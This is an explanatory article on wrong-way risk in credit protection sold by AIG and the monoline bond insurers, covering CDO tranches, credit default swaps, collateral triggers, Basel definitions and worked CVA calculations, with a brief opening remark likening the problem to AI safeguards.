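# Wrong-way risk: how credit protection from AIG and the bond insurers failed, and what it means for AI safeguards

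## What was insured, and who sold the protection

Wrong-way risk is the danger that a firm that has promised to pay becomes less able to do so as the amount it owes grows. It did great damage in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks in the United States and Europe held securities backed by American home loans, and many of them had paid the insurance group AIG, or specialist bond insurers, to cover the losses if those securities failed. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, several of the sellers owed more than they could pay, because they had all insured much the same thing. Safeguards outside finance, such as those that developers put on AI models, may have the same weakness if the conditions that make them necessary also disable them.

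### From home loans to super-senior tranches

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower with a weak credit record. In the years before the crisis, lenders sold most of these loans to securities firms, which pooled thousands of them and issued bonds backed by the pool. The borrowers' monthly payments funded the interest and principal on the bonds. The firms divided the bonds into tranches, which took losses in a fixed order, so that cautious investors and those willing to take more risk could invest in the same pool.

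A $100 pool of loans might be divided into three tranches. The lowest absorbs the first $5 of losses, the middle one the next $15 and the top one the last $80. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the lowest tranche loses $4 of its $5 and the others lose nothing. If they fail to repay $12, the lowest tranche loses all $5 and the middle one loses $7 of its $15. The top tranche loses nothing until losses pass $20, which bankers call its attachment point. If losses reach $30, it loses $10 of its $80. Investors in the lower tranches earn more interest because they bear losses before the top tranche does.

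Real mortgage bonds had more tranches than this, each graded by the credit rating agencies. Tranches with the top grade, AAA, sold easily, but those in the middle, with grades such as BBB or A, did not. *The CDO Machine* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), a chapter from the official American inquiry into the crisis, describes how securities firms bought the middling tranches of many mortgage bonds, pooled them, and issued a new set of tranches against the pool, called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. "So we created the investor," a Credit Suisse banker told a conference in Phoenix. Most of the new securities were graded AAA, although the pool behind them consisted largely of tranches graded BBB or A. The CDO's own middling tranches often went into further CDOs.

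The rating agencies accepted this because they believed in diversification. They reasoned that if one mortgage bond went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time. Extending the $100 example shows how much depended on that belief. A CDO now holds the middle tranches of ten mortgage pools, each divided into the three tranches above. The CDO is scaled to $100 and cut in the same way, at $5 and $20. If one mortgage pool loses $20 and the other nine lose less than $5 each, one of the ten middle tranches is worthless, the CDO loses $10, and its top tranche is untouched.

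If all ten pools lose $12.50 instead, every middle tranche loses half its value, even though no pool has done as badly as the one that collapsed. The CDO loses $50, and its top tranche loses $30 of its $80. If every pool loses $20, the CDO's top tranche is wiped out, while the top tranches of the original mortgage bonds are still whole. The thinner the tranches in the CDO's pool, the smaller the rise in mortgage losses that takes its top tranche from safe to worthless. The commission found that borrowers did default in large numbers in one region after another, and that the mortgage bonds fell together.

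A CDO usually had a larger slice above its AAA slice, called the super-senior tranche. ISDA's *Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), a review by the derivatives industry's trade body, defines it as the part of a CDO with more protection beneath it than a AAA grade requires. If the rating agencies required a $15 cushion on a $100 CDO, bankers could sell the slice that absorbed losses from $15 to $20 as AAA and call the remaining $80 super-senior. Anyone who trusted the AAA grade had to consider the super-senior tranche even safer. Bond insurers liked this tranche because they thought default "very remote", according to GlobalCapital's *Global Monolines Tip-Toeing Back Into CDOs*.

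*AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2014) reports that AIG structured its cover so that its model showed no loss with 99.85 per cent confidence, in a scenario whose average case was the worst recession since the Second World War. In August 2007 Joseph Cassano, who ran the AIG unit that sold the protection, told investors that he could hardly picture "losing $1 in any of those transactions". The Congressional Oversight Panel, in *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010), observed that Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had put the same undue faith in the ratings as AIG had.

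### Credit default swaps and bond guarantees

Most of the protection took the form of a credit default swap, or CDS. The buyer pays the seller a regular fee, usually every quarter, set as a percentage of the notional amount, which is the face value of the protected debt. If no "credit event", such as a missed payment, occurs before the contract ends, the seller keeps the fees and owes nothing. If one does occur, the seller must cover the buyer's loss in one of two ways set by the contract. Suppose a bank has protection on the $80 tranche, which defaults and trades at $50. Under cash settlement, the seller pays the bank the $30 difference. Under physical settlement, the bank hands over the tranche and receives $80 for it. The bank ends up with $80 either way, if the seller can pay.

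A buyer of protection does not have to own the debt. Goldman Sachs, AIG's largest customer for this cover, told SIGTARP, the inspector general for the US bank rescue programme, that it did not hold the CDOs in question. It had sold protection on them to its own clients and then bought matching protection from AIG.

The traditional alternative was a guarantee from a monoline insurer, a company legally limited to guaranteeing bonds and similar debts. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* (2008) explains, the guarantee covers interest when due and the eventual return of principal. The insurer generally does not have to pay early, even after a default. If the $80 tranche falls to $50 because investors expect a default, but the interest still arrives, the insurer owes nothing yet.

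The two contracts can cover the same risk but differ in law. State regulators supervise insurance companies and make them hold reserves against claims, but before the crisis no general rule required CDS sellers to hold capital against their promises. A CDS is also tradeable. An insurer can sometimes refuse a claim on grounds that a CDS seller cannot use. GlobalCapital's *Negotiating Insurance Transformer Transactions* illustrates this difference with JP Morgan Chase's attempt to collect from insurers after the energy company Enron collapsed. A bank that wanted certainty of payment therefore had reason to prefer the swap.

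Companies also accounted for CDSs and insurance policies differently. A company must carry a CDS at its current market value and report each change in that value as income or loss, but it does not revalue an insurance policy this way. When default on a protected tranche becomes more likely, a bank with a CDS reports a gain on the contract, which offsets its loss on the tranche, and the seller reports a loss. With an insurance policy on the same tranche, neither side would record a change in the policy's value.

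Monolines nevertheless wrote much of their CDO cover as CDSs. State regulators generally did not let insurance companies sell swaps, so each monoline set up a separate company to sell the CDSs and guaranteed what that company owed. The trade called these companies transformers because their purpose was to turn a financial guarantee into a swap, according to Mondaq's *Monoline Insurers Confusion in the Credit Default Swap Market*. The monolines had little reason of their own to prefer swaps, and one executive complained to GlobalCapital that market-value accounting made a monoline's earnings unpredictable. The insurers' trade association told the Congressional Research Service that the demand came from customers, who wanted swaps for accounting and regulatory reasons.

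The association added that most of these swaps copied the payment terms of the old guarantee. In the bank's accounts, the protection rose in value as soon as the CDO fell, as a CDS should, but the insurer would pay only as interest and principal fell due, perhaps over many years. Until then, the bank held little more than a growing claim on the insurer.

### Collateral and rating triggers

A bank that buys a CDS reduces its exposure to the debt but takes on counterparty risk, the risk that the other side of the contract fails while it owes money. The usual remedy is collateral. When the market price of the protected debt falls, the buyer makes a collateral call, and the seller hands over cash or securities to cover what it would now owe. If the price recovers, the buyer returns the collateral. McDonald and Paulson point out that full collateral keeps resetting the contract's value to zero,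 so either side could leave without owing the other anything.

Many contracts require less than that and set a threshold, an amount the seller may owe without posting collateral. If the $80 tranche falls to $70 and the threshold is $4, the seller owes $10 and posts $6 in collateral. The unsecured $4 is in effect a loan from the buyer to the seller.

Thresholds often depend on the seller's credit rating, under a clause called a rating trigger. If a downgrade cuts the threshold to zero, the seller in the example must post another $4 in collateral at once, even though the price of the tranche has not moved. Other triggers let the buyer end the contract. These terms were ordinary. The Congressional Oversight Panel cites industry surveys in which 97 per cent of credit derivative trades had some collateral arrangement and nearly all firms used rating triggers when setting their thresholds.

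A downgrade trigger makes sense for one buyer facing one seller, since it secures the debt before the seller weakens further. It works much less well when dozens of buyers hold similar clauses against the same firm. A downgrade then leads them all to demand collateral at once, when the firm finds it hardest to raise cash, and the demands may provoke the next downgrade. ISDA faulted dealers for not asking whether such a collateral call would make the seller fail instead of protecting its creditors.

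Collateral calls follow the market price, so a seller can run out of money even if it is right that a tranche will go on paying for years. Its forecasts of default may leave out this risk. AIG had agreed to post collateral if prices fell or if agencies cut its rating. Monolines had mostly avoided such terms because their high ratings gave them the bargaining power to resist, and *The CDO Machine* adds that insurance regulations forbade them to pay out before actual losses occurred. Some monoline contracts did call for collateral, but only after several downgrades, when the insurer was unlikely to have it.

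### AIG Financial Products and the monolines

AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurance group AIG, was based in Connecticut and had a large office in London. AIG guaranteed the unit's debts and had held a AAA rating from Standard & Poor's since 1983. Very few financial companies had that rating. Describing the sales pitch, Gene Park, a managing director at the unit, told the inquiry commission that nobody wants to buy "disaster protection from someone who is not going to be around".

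The unit sold its first CDS to JP Morgan in 1998. At first it mainly protected corporate debt. It began protecting CDOs that contained mortgage bonds in 2004, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel, or in 2003, according to McDonald and Paulson. By the end of 2007 it had protected $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of these CDOs. Unlike a dealer, it did not offset the protection it sold by buying protection elsewhere. The Panel calls the CDO book a one-way, long-term bet on the American mortgage market.

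In December 2005 the unit decided to stop writing cover on CDOs that contained subprime loans, though it completed a handful of deals in early 2006. Its lawyers told the Panel that the unit had seen lending standards decline. This was good judgement, but it applied only to new business. AIG kept the contracts it had already sold and made no serious attempt to hedge them. The managers of some insured CDOs could also replace old securities with new ones, so loans from 2006 and 2007, the worst years, entered deals that AIG had approved earlier.

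Monolines took over the business. The oldest, Ambac, was less than forty years old, and the industry had grown up on municipal bonds, which rarely default. A town with no reputation among investors could pay Ambac or MBIA for a guarantee and borrow at AAA rates. Municipal bonds still accounted for 60 per cent of the industry's business in 2008, with pools of loans and similar securities at 26 per cent. The twelve companies that made up nearly all of the industry collected $3.2 billion in premiums in 2006 and stood behind $2.3 trillion of bonds. So small a premium on so large a promise is reasonable if defaults are few and scattered, and the whole model depended on keeping the AAA rating, without which a monoline could hardly sell a new policy. (ACA, a small monoline with a rating of only A, was the exception.)

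The size of the new business is hard to state exactly. ISDA found that four banking groups alone had more than $100 billion of monoline cover in 2008. That is well above AIG's total on mortgage CDOs, but it includes protection on other assets, such as commercial mortgages. The direction of the trade is clear. Gibson (2007) wrote *Credit Derivatives and Risk Management* for the Federal Reserve in May 2007, before the worst of the losses. He singled out insurers and financial guarantors as one-sided participants in the market, because they were net sellers of protection to dealers.

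### Why banks bought

The Oversight Panel thought it odd that AIG saw no risk in the contracts when the buyers evidently did. But many buyers had reasons for buying them other than protection against a loss they expected.

Bank regulators require banks to hold capital, a cushion of shareholders' money, in proportion to their assets, and they required less for assets that a suitable firm had guaranteed. In an example from the Congressional Oversight Panel, a European bank with $1 billion of loans might need $80 million of capital. If it split the pool, left the first $80 million of losses in a junior tranche and bought protection from AIG on the other $920 million, it could hold much less capital. It could spend part of the freed capital on AIG's fee and lend out the rest. Such contracts made up $379 billion of AIG's $527 billion of credit protection. They mostly covered corporate loans and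 sound European mortgages, and caused AIG few losses. But American banks could get a similar reduction in required capital by buying protection on mortgage securities.

Another attraction was early profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank holds a $1 billion super-senior tranche that pays 0.5 per cent a year more than the bank's cost of borrowing, and that a monoline charges 0.2 per cent a year to protect it. The bank keeps $3 million a year, or $21 million over seven years. If it carries both the tranche and the CDS at market value and treats the pair as free of risk, it can count nearly all of that $21 million as profit on the day of the trade. An insurance policy would not have allowed this so readily. The customers asked for CDSs on accounting grounds, and the bonuses of the bankers involved rose with each year's business. Both facts fit this motive, though they do not prove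 it.

Banks also sought protection on tranches that investors would not buy. A bank could not complete a CDO until every tranche had a holder, and the super-senior tranche was by far the largest and paid the least. A guarantee from a AAA company made it easier to sell, or easier to justify keeping. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC) found that after AIG withdrew, the firms that arranged CDOs, above all Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, kept more and more of the senior tranches themselves. In 2007, as the mortgage market worsened, banks hurried to buy protection on the super-senior tranches they still held. By then the most likely sellers were monolines that had already insured tens of billions of dollars of the same kind of CDO.

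## What wrong-way risk is, and what it is not

A bank that buys protection does not know whether the seller will fail, or how much the seller will owe if it does. Wrong-way risk arises when the seller is more likely to fail in the circumstances in which it owes more. Risk.net's *Wrong way risk* quotes ISDA's definition, under which exposure to a counterparty is "adversely correlated with the credit quality of that counterparty".

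### An exact definition

Exposure is what one side would lose if the other failed and paid nothing. *Counterparty Risk FAQ* (Brigo, 2011) defines it as the market value of all contracts with a counterparty, or zero if that value is negative. A bank therefore has no exposure to a counterparty if, on balance, it owes that counterparty money.

*Wrong-Way Risk Models* (Vrins, 2016) distinguishes a contract's average exposure over all outcomes from its average exposure when the counterparty defaults. The risk is wrong-way if exposure is higher on average in default, meaning that the counterparty tends to owe more when it fails, and right-way if exposure is lower.

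Suppose a seller will owe a bank $40 on a tranche in one year out of ten and nothing in the other nine, so the bank's average exposure is $4. Suppose also that the seller has a one-in-ten chance of failing in any year. If its failure has nothing to do with mortgages, the bank loses $4 on average when the seller fails. If the seller fails only in the year when the tranche collapses, the bank loses $40. The average exposure and the seller's chance of failing are the same in both cases, so a bank that looked only at those two figures would miss the difference.

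Vrins illustrates right-way risk with a call option on the counterparty's own shares, which gives its holder the right to buy those shares at a fixed price. The option is worth most when the share price is high, which is when the counterparty is unlikely to be near bankruptcy.

Most definitions refer to correlation, which can mislead. Turlakov, in *Wrong-way risk, credit and funding*, objects that correlation mostly describes the centre of a distribution and gives little control over extreme events, and recommends working through scenarios instead. His objection matters a great deal for super-senior tranches. In an ordinary year, neither the price of such a tranche nor the credit of the monoline protecting it moved much, so the correlation measured over those years would have given little cause for worry. Comparing the averages is better in principle because they include the extreme outcomes,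 but someone still has to estimate how likely those outcomes are.

### General and specific wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors whose standards national regulators turn into rules, distinguishes two types of wrong-way risk. Under its *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), general wrong-way risk exists where counterparties' chances of defaulting are "positively correlated with general market risk factors". Specific wrong-way risk exists where the amount at stake with one counterparty rises with that counterparty's own chance of defaulting, "due to the nature of the transactions with the counterparty". The Committee had published almost identical definitions before the crisis, in a 2006 annex to its Basel II rules, *Treatment of Counterparty Credit Risk and Cross-Product Netting*.

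A property company with large floating-rate debts might sign a swap on which its payments to a bank rise with interest rates. When rates go up, the company owes the bank more and has less to pay with. This is general wrong-way risk, because a market factor raises both the amount owed and the chance of default. If the company instead borrows from the bank and pledges its own shares as collateral, the shares lose their value as the company approaches bankruptcy, whatever interest rates do. That risk comes from the terms of the deal, so it is called specific wrong-way risk.

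Taken literally, the Committee's definition of the general type is incomplete. It connects the counterparty's default to market factors but leaves out the amount the counterparty owes. The property company is more likely to fail when interest rates rise, so it would meet the definition even if its only contract with the bank were a purchase of coffee. *Counterparty Risk Treatment of OTC Derivatives and Securities Financing Transactions* (2003), by the trade bodies ISDA, TBMA and LIBA, fills this gap by describing a counterparty whose credit quality may move with some economy-wide factor that also affects "the value of the derivative portfolio itself".

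### Ordinary counterparty risk, concentration and contagion

A lender knows it stands to lose the unpaid balance if a borrower fails. *Wrong way risk II*, also on Risk.net, says the traditional practice of measuring exposure without regard to who the counterparty is comes from lending. The practice suits loans, but the amount owed on a swap changes with the market, and the same changes may affect the counterparty's ability to pay. Wrong-way risk is the danger that this link adds to ordinary counterparty risk.

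A seller's credit rating is therefore only part of what a buyer needs to know. It is a judgement of how likely the seller is to fail in general, and the buyer needs to know how likely the seller is to fail when the protected debt has defaulted. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, ISDA, LIBA and IACPM (2003) argued that a seller rated BBB could "perfectly" cover a loan rated A, as long as the seller and the borrower were not strongly correlated in default. They were lobbying for lower capital requirements, and "perfectly" is too strong because both might still fail by chance, but they were right that the correlation matters.

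Concentration means that a large share of a firm's exposure is to one counterparty or one source of risk. A bank that bought all its CDO protection from one seller with no other exposure to mortgages would be concentrated, but it might have little wrong-way risk. If it instead spread its purchases over seven monolines, it would look diversified, but one mortgage collapse could ruin all seven. The two problems often occur together, because a seller's own concentration can create wrong-way risk for its customers. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), its current guidelines for banks, warns that leverage and concentration can tie a firm's solvency to the performance of its portfolio. Buyers of credit protection had few sellers to choose from. ISDA and the other bodies conceded this in 2003, when they cited the rating agency Fitch's finding that the counterparty risk was concentrated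 in ten global banks and dealers.

In contagion, one failure causes another, as when a bank fails because it was relying on payments from a monoline that has failed. Mortgage defaults, by contrast, could ruin both a monoline and the CDO it protected without either failure causing the other.

This distinction is less clear for a very large counterparty. Pykhtin and Sokol, in *Exposure under systemic impact*, note that the default of a systemically important firm can itself move markets before the firm's counterparties have closed out (ended their contracts and settled what each side owes). The firm may then owe more because it has failed. They count this as wrong-way risk too, and it would raise the average exposure at default just as a common cause does. A buyer can avoid a common cause by choosing a seller in an unrelated business, but that does not help if the seller is so large that its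 failure would move every market.

### Three routes to joint failure

In the simplest case, a seller fails along with the asset it protects because it owns the same kind of asset. Citigroup, for example, had kept super-senior tranches. If it had also sold another bank protection on such tranches, a fall in their value would have increased what Citigroup owed while using up the capital it needed to pay. Even if the protection contract is small, losses on the seller's own holdings can leave it unable to pay.

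A seller that owns only government bonds can still fail if it has sold too much protection for its capital. If it has $1 billion of capital and has sold $50 billion of protection, a 2 per cent loss on the protected debt uses up all its capital. If losses rise further, the buyers' claims grow, but the seller still has only $1 billion to pay them.

This second danger depends on the claims arriving together. The same seller could survive for decades if the protected debts defaulted one at a time, with new premiums coming in between, as happened to the monolines with municipal bonds. A buyer can hardly judge the danger from its own contract, because the danger depends on what the seller has promised everyone else. Investors did come to fear it with the monolines. When the rating agencies put all of them under review, Mondaq reported a general concern that they lacked the capital to absorb losses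 on the securities they had guaranteed.

A seller with enough money to cover its eventual losses can still fail before they arrive, if falling prices trigger collateral calls it cannot meet. Archegos Capital Management, a private investment firm, collapsed this way in 2021. It had used derivatives to bet on a few shares, rather than selling credit protection. According to the Basel Committee, several technology stocks that tended to move together made sudden large moves, and Archegos could not meet the enormous collateral call that followed. The Committee adds that the usual models of exposure often leave out defaults of this kind.

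Monolines, which had mostly avoided posting collateral, were largely safe from this kind of failure, but their customers held unsecured claims instead.

### Four test cases

A company that sells put options on its own shares is in effect insuring the buyer against the company's failure. The Basel Committee's rules for banks that model their own exposures give this as their example of specific wrong-way risk. A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Suppose a company sells a bank puts on its own shares at $100. If the shares fall to $20, the company owes the bank $80 a share and is probably in trouble. If it goes bankrupt and the shares become worthless, it owes $100 a share, most of which the bank is unlikely to recover.

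Suppose an airline agrees with a bank to pay $80 a barrel for next year's fuel, whatever the market price. If oil falls to $50, the airline owes the bank $30 a barrel. Cheap oil is usually good for airlines, but one that has fixed the price of all its fuel gains nothing on that fuel, and it may lose passengers to rivals that pay the lower price. The bank's risk is more likely to be right-way when plentiful supply has lowered the oil price, and wrong-way when a collapse in demand has. In 2020 the pandemic emptied airports and pushed down the oil price at the same time, so an airline with this contract would have owed the bank money when it had hardly any passengers. A single correlation calculated over many years would mix the two cases.

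An insurer in an earthquake zone covers the houses of a single city against fire and earthquakes. It can easily pay a claim for a kitchen fire. After an earthquake, it receives thousands of claims at once, many for entire houses, and may not have enough capital to pay them. If it has invested in local buildings, it also loses part of that capital in the earthquake. A householder therefore has severe wrong-way risk on the earthquake cover but only ordinary counterparty risk on the fire cover, even though the same company sold both in one policy.

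Protection that a bank sells on its own government's bonds is plainly wrong-way, even if the bank has no legal tie to the government. Banks commonly own many of their government's bonds, and their borrowers depend on the national economy. A government that defaults also cannot rescue the bank. ISDA and the other bodies surveyed 21 firms for their 2003 letter and found that they used both legal and economic tests for wrong-way risk. A legal test based on ownership or control would miss this bank, but an economic test, such as whether the seller and the borrower do business in the same place, would catch it. Three of the firms forbade buying protection from related sellers, and four did not recognise wrong-way risk or hold capital specifically against it.

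### Where the term came from

The idea was in print by early 1999, though it is not clear who coined the term. That February, the Federal Reserve told examiners in its *Supervisory Guidance Regarding Counterparty Credit Risk Management* (1999) to look closely at cases where the exposure to a counterparty grows while its credit quality deteriorates. The guidance, which does not use the words "wrong-way", drew on banks' losses in the Asian crisis of 1997 and the market turmoil of 1998, which brought down the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

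Currency contracts show why the Asian crisis drew attention to the problem. Suppose an Indonesian company has agreed to pay a foreign bank dollars in exchange for rupiah. If the rupiah collapses, the dollars the company owes are worth far more than the rupiah it will receive, and the collapse has probably wrecked its business. JP Morgan called the problem "relatedness" and published a method for calculating such exposures in *Risk* magazine in July 1999. In a later GlobalCapital article, *Current Perspectives On Modeling Relatedness Risk For Derivatives Portfolios*, the bank's staff wrote that they had come to see it throughout credit and equity derivatives as well as in currencies.

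According to MSCI, twelve large banks formed the Counterparty Risk Management Policy Group in January 1999, and the group published its report that June. The Basel Committee still acknowledges, in its rules on exposure models, that it drew heavily on the report.

The division into general and specific wrong-way risk comes from a letter ISDA sent to a Basel task force in September 2001. The letter was part of a discussion of how to measure exposure on derivatives, and ISDA deliberately left credit derivatives out of the measure it proposed. The industry also doubted that general wrong-way risk mattered much. Michael Gibson, the Federal Reserve economist who later singled out financial guarantors as one-sided sellers in 2007, had written that exposure and default "will typically be correlated". In their 2003 paper, ISDA, TBMA and LIBA asked what data he had to show this.

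### Which type was a monoline?

Dealers lost billions of dollars on wrong-way exposures to monolines (Pengelly, *Going the wrong way*, *Risk*). Yet those exposures are hard to place in either of the Committee's categories.

There is a good case for calling the wrong-way risk in these contracts general. American mortgage defaults affected the whole market, not just one contract, and they reduced the value of the super-senior tranches and weakened the monolines at the same time. There is also a good case for calling the risk specific. *Wrong-way Risk and Credit Derivatives*, a section of Jon Gregory's textbook on counterparty risk, says that credit derivatives "effectively represent an entire asset class of wrong-way risk". Gregory considers this a direct result of how the products work. The buyer has a claim when one party defaults but loses it if the protection seller defaults too, and the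 danger increases with the correlation between the two.

Protection on a super-senior tranche is an extreme case of wrong-way risk. The junior tranches absorb isolated defaults, so the bank has a claim only after mortgages have failed in large numbers. By then, the monoline's other customers are likely to have claims too.

Even so, the danger also depended on the tens of billions of dollars of similar promises that the monoline had made to others. If the bank had bought the same CDS from a seller with ample capital and no other mortgage business, it would have had far less wrong-way risk. A customer whose guarantee from the same monoline covered only a school district's bonds would have run the risk of the monoline failing, but would have had no particular reason to expect a large claim when it did. Neither of the Committee's definitions mentions a seller's other promises.

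The legal test does not fit the monolines any better. Under the rules for exposure models, the strictest treatment of specific wrong-way risk applies only where the counterparty and the issuer of the underlying debt are legally connected, and a monoline ordinarily had no legal connection to the CDOs it covered. The Basel Committee goes further in its 2026 guidelines, asking banks to consider applying the specific label to a counterparty that is "significantly economically dependent on its underlying exposure". That is closer to the monolines' situation, but whether it would have included them is debatable. Most of their business was in municipal bonds, so they did not depend on CDOs by volume, but the CDOs alone could ruin them in a mortgage collapse.

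Some banks had already moved away from fixed categories. ISDA, LIBA and IACPM found in their 2003 survey that firms increasingly regarded wrong-way risk as a point on a "continuum" of default correlations between pairs of companies. This approach suits the monolines better, since a bank can ask how strong the link is without first deciding what type it is. The bank must still choose a number, however. One firm in the survey used correlations between seller and borrower that averaged 25 per cent and varied widely from pair to pair, while another used 45 per cent for every pair. The firms agreed that the market price of a CDS on a single company showed no sign of depending on this correlation, although they said that prices for protection on baskets of debts reflected it.

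## What protection is worth when the seller and the asset fail together

Assuming a correlation of 45 per cent rather than 25 per cent changes what the protection is worth. Calculating that value requires only a few quantities, and the seller's credit rating supplies just one of them.

### Subtracting what the seller will not pay

Call the loss on the protected asset L. If the seller could never fail, the protection would be worth the average of L over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is written E[L]. A seller that fails pays only a share R of what it owes, known as the recovery rate, and the buyer loses the rest. The shortfall arises only where the seller fails, so the formula needs a switch, 1(seller fails), which equals 1 in those outcomes and 0 in all others:

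Value of protection = E[L] − E[(1 − R) · L · 1(seller fails)]

The second term is the simplest form of the credit valuation adjustment, or CVA. The formula covers a single period and leaves out the buyer's fee. "Fails" here means the seller fails before paying.

Suppose an asset has a 2 per cent chance of losing $50 million this year and otherwise loses nothing. Its expected loss, E[L], is then $1 million. The seller has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing, and if it fails it pays 20 per cent of its debts. If the seller fails in the same year that the asset makes its loss, the buyer is therefore left $40 million short.

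If the two events are independent, the probability that both happen is 2 per cent times 1.5 per cent, or 0.03 per cent. The expected shortfall is $12,000, so the protection is worth $988,000, which is 1.2 per cent less than the same promise from a perfectly safe seller. A bank could reasonably treat that difference as minor.

Now suppose the seller has insured many similar assets, and has a 60 per cent chance of failing if this one suffers its loss. The chance of both happening is 1.2 per cent, so the expected shortfall is $480,000 and the protection is worth $520,000, 48 per cent less than the same protection from a safe seller. The seller's overall chance of failing is still 1.5 per cent, but 1.2 percentage points of that now fall in the outcome where the buyer has a claim. In a year without the loss, its chance of failing is only about 0.3 per cent, so anyone who watched it through a run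 of such years would think it safer than the seller in the first case.

If a loss can have only one size and the recovery rate R is fixed, the protection loses a share of its value equal to (1 − R) × P(seller fails | loss), where the vertical bar means "given". The formula does not include the seller's overall failure rate.

The recovery rate matters much more when the seller's failure is linked to the asset's. If the buyer recovered nothing, the reduction would rise from 1.2 to 1.5 per cent under independence, but from 48 to 60 per cent with the link. Recovery is also likely to be poor with the link, because a seller ruined by the insured losses must divide its remaining assets among many claimants. Turnbull (2005), in *The Pricing Implications of Counterparty Risk For Non Linear Credit Products*, assumes that recoveries are independent of everything else in his model, but acknowledges research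 showing that they fall when defaults rise.

### The CVA sum and the independence assumption

Real contracts last for years, and a buyer can lose money before the asset defaults. If the seller fails first, the buyer must replace the protection at the current market price, which may have risen sharply. Turnbull distinguishes this loss from the simpler case where the asset defaults and the seller fails before settling. The buyer's exposure on any date is therefore the cost of replacing the contract or, once the asset has defaulted, the claim.

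Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, set out how a dealer usually calculates the adjustment. The dealer divides the remaining life of its contracts with a counterparty into steps. For each step it estimates the probability of default (PD) from the counterparty's credit spreads, the extra interest that investors demand for the risk of lending to it. It then simulates many possible paths for the market and averages the exposure across them at the middle of the step, which gives the expected exposure (EE). With exposures discounted to today's money, the sum is:

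CVA = (1 − R) × (EE₁ × PD₁ + EE₂ × PD₂ + … + EEₙ × PDₙ)

In one example, a three-year contract has expected exposures of $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, the seller has a 1.5 per cent chance of failing in each year, and the recovery is 20 per cent. Without discounting, the credit valuation adjustment (CVA) is 0.8 × 1.5 per cent × $6 million, or $72,000.

Each multiplication in the sum replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. In general the two differ by a covariance, which measures how far exposure and failure move together:

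E[exposure × 1(seller fails)] = EE × PD + covariance

If exposure and failure are independent, the covariance is zero and the sum is right. In the $50 million example, EE × PD is $15,000. With the 60 per cent link, the true average of the product is $600,000, so the standard sum would miss $585,000 of it. (Taking off the 20 per cent recovery turns $15,000 and $600,000 into the $12,000 and $480,000 above.)

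Vrins also gives the general formula, which does not assume that exposure and default are independent. It replaces each expected exposure with the expected exposure given that the counterparty defaults at that moment. If the exposures in the three-year contract averaged ten times as much when the seller failed, the CVA would be $720,000.

It is convenient to assume that a counterparty's default is independent of the exposure to it. *Affine term structure models* (2019) points out that the CVA calculated this way does not depend on how anyone models default, since it needs only the default probabilities, which can come from market prices. Once there is wrong-way risk, the CVA depends on the model. A bank that drops the independence assumption therefore gives up a figure that everyone can reproduce, and its own staff have to defend the new one.

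Most methods adjust the exposure, but Hull and White adjust the default probability instead. They let the counterparty's hazard rate, which is its chance of failing in the next short interval if it has survived so far, vary along each simulated path of the market. For a gold producer, it might rise as the price of gold falls. It can also depend on the value of the dealer's contracts with the counterparty, so that the counterparty is more likely to fail on the paths where it owes the dealer most. They then set the overall level of the hazard rate so that the average default probability still matches the one implied by credit spreads. The $50 million example is a simple version of this method, with a failure rate of 60 per cent in one state and 0.3 per cent in the other, averaging 1.5 per cent.

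That last version of the model would suit a monoline. When a bank's claim on the monoline grows because CDO prices have fallen, other customers' claims are probably growing too, so the bank can use its own claim as a rough gauge of what the monoline owes others, which it cannot see. In tests on portfolios of 25 contracts driven by five market variables, Hull and White found that wrong-way risk had a significant effect on CVA, and that the percentage effect depended on the collateral terms. The bank still has to estimate the link between its claim and the monoline's risk of default from historical data or judgement, and no monoline had a history of paying claims through a nationwide mortgage collapse.

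The seller can make the same adjustment to its own debts. Oddly, it can then report a gain when it becomes less likely to pay them, because their market value falls. Citigroup reported a net gain of $2.5 billion of this kind for the first quarter of 2009, mainly because its own credit had worsened (Brigo and Capponi, 2008, *Bilateral counterparty risk valuation with stochastic dynamical models*). Monolines made such adjustments on their CDO cover under FAS 157, an American accounting standard. *CVA calculation for CDS on super senior ABS CDO* argues that their method vastly overstated the benefit, and that the seller's recovery rate is a critical input.

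### What a good rating can guarantee

A buyer who knows only how likely the seller is to fail overall, and how likely the insured loss is, can still work out the worst case. The seller cannot fail together with the asset more often than it fails altogether. Dividing by the probability of the loss gives:

P(seller fails | loss) ≤ min(1, P(seller fails) / P(loss))

In the example, the limit is 1.5 divided by 2, or 75 per cent. At that limit the protection is worth $400,000, or 40 per cent of what it would be worth from a safe seller. In the next table, the seller and the 20 per cent recovery stay the same, and only the probability of the insured loss changes.

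| Chance of the insured loss | Highest possible chance that the seller fails, given the loss | Least the protection can be worth, compared with a safe seller's |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | 96% |
| 10% | 15% | 88% |
| 2% | 75% | 40% |
| 1.5% or less | 100% | 20% |

A seller that fails in 1.5 per cent of years must cover most losses that happen in 30 per cent of years, because it does not fail often enough to miss many. But it could miss every loss that is as rare as its own failure. A seller with a better rating has the same problem with rarer losses. If its chance of failing is 0.1 per cent, it can miss at most 5 per cent of losses that have a 2 per cent chance, but it could miss every loss that has a chance of 0.1 per cent or less.

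Super-senior protection falls in the bottom row of the table by construction. Anyone who believed the ratings had to think the tranche was at least as safe as the AAA monoline that insured it, and therefore that the monoline was at least as likely to fail as the tranche was to take a loss. The limit was therefore 100 per cent, because the monoline could fail every time a super-senior tranche did without contradicting its rating.

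The limit is possible, but reaching it takes an extreme assumption. The seller in the example would have to fail only in years when the asset made its loss, and never through fraud or a bad investment of its own. Kenyon and Green (2016), in *Option-Based Pricing of Wrong Way Risk for CVA*, derive the general form of the worst case by keeping the counterparty's default probability fixed and placing all of it on the outcomes with the highest exposure. They object to this result because it makes default certain on some paths and impossible on the rest, which implies a hazard rate with infinite variance. They instead assume a limited spread of default probabilities and match the largest probability with the largest exposure, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.

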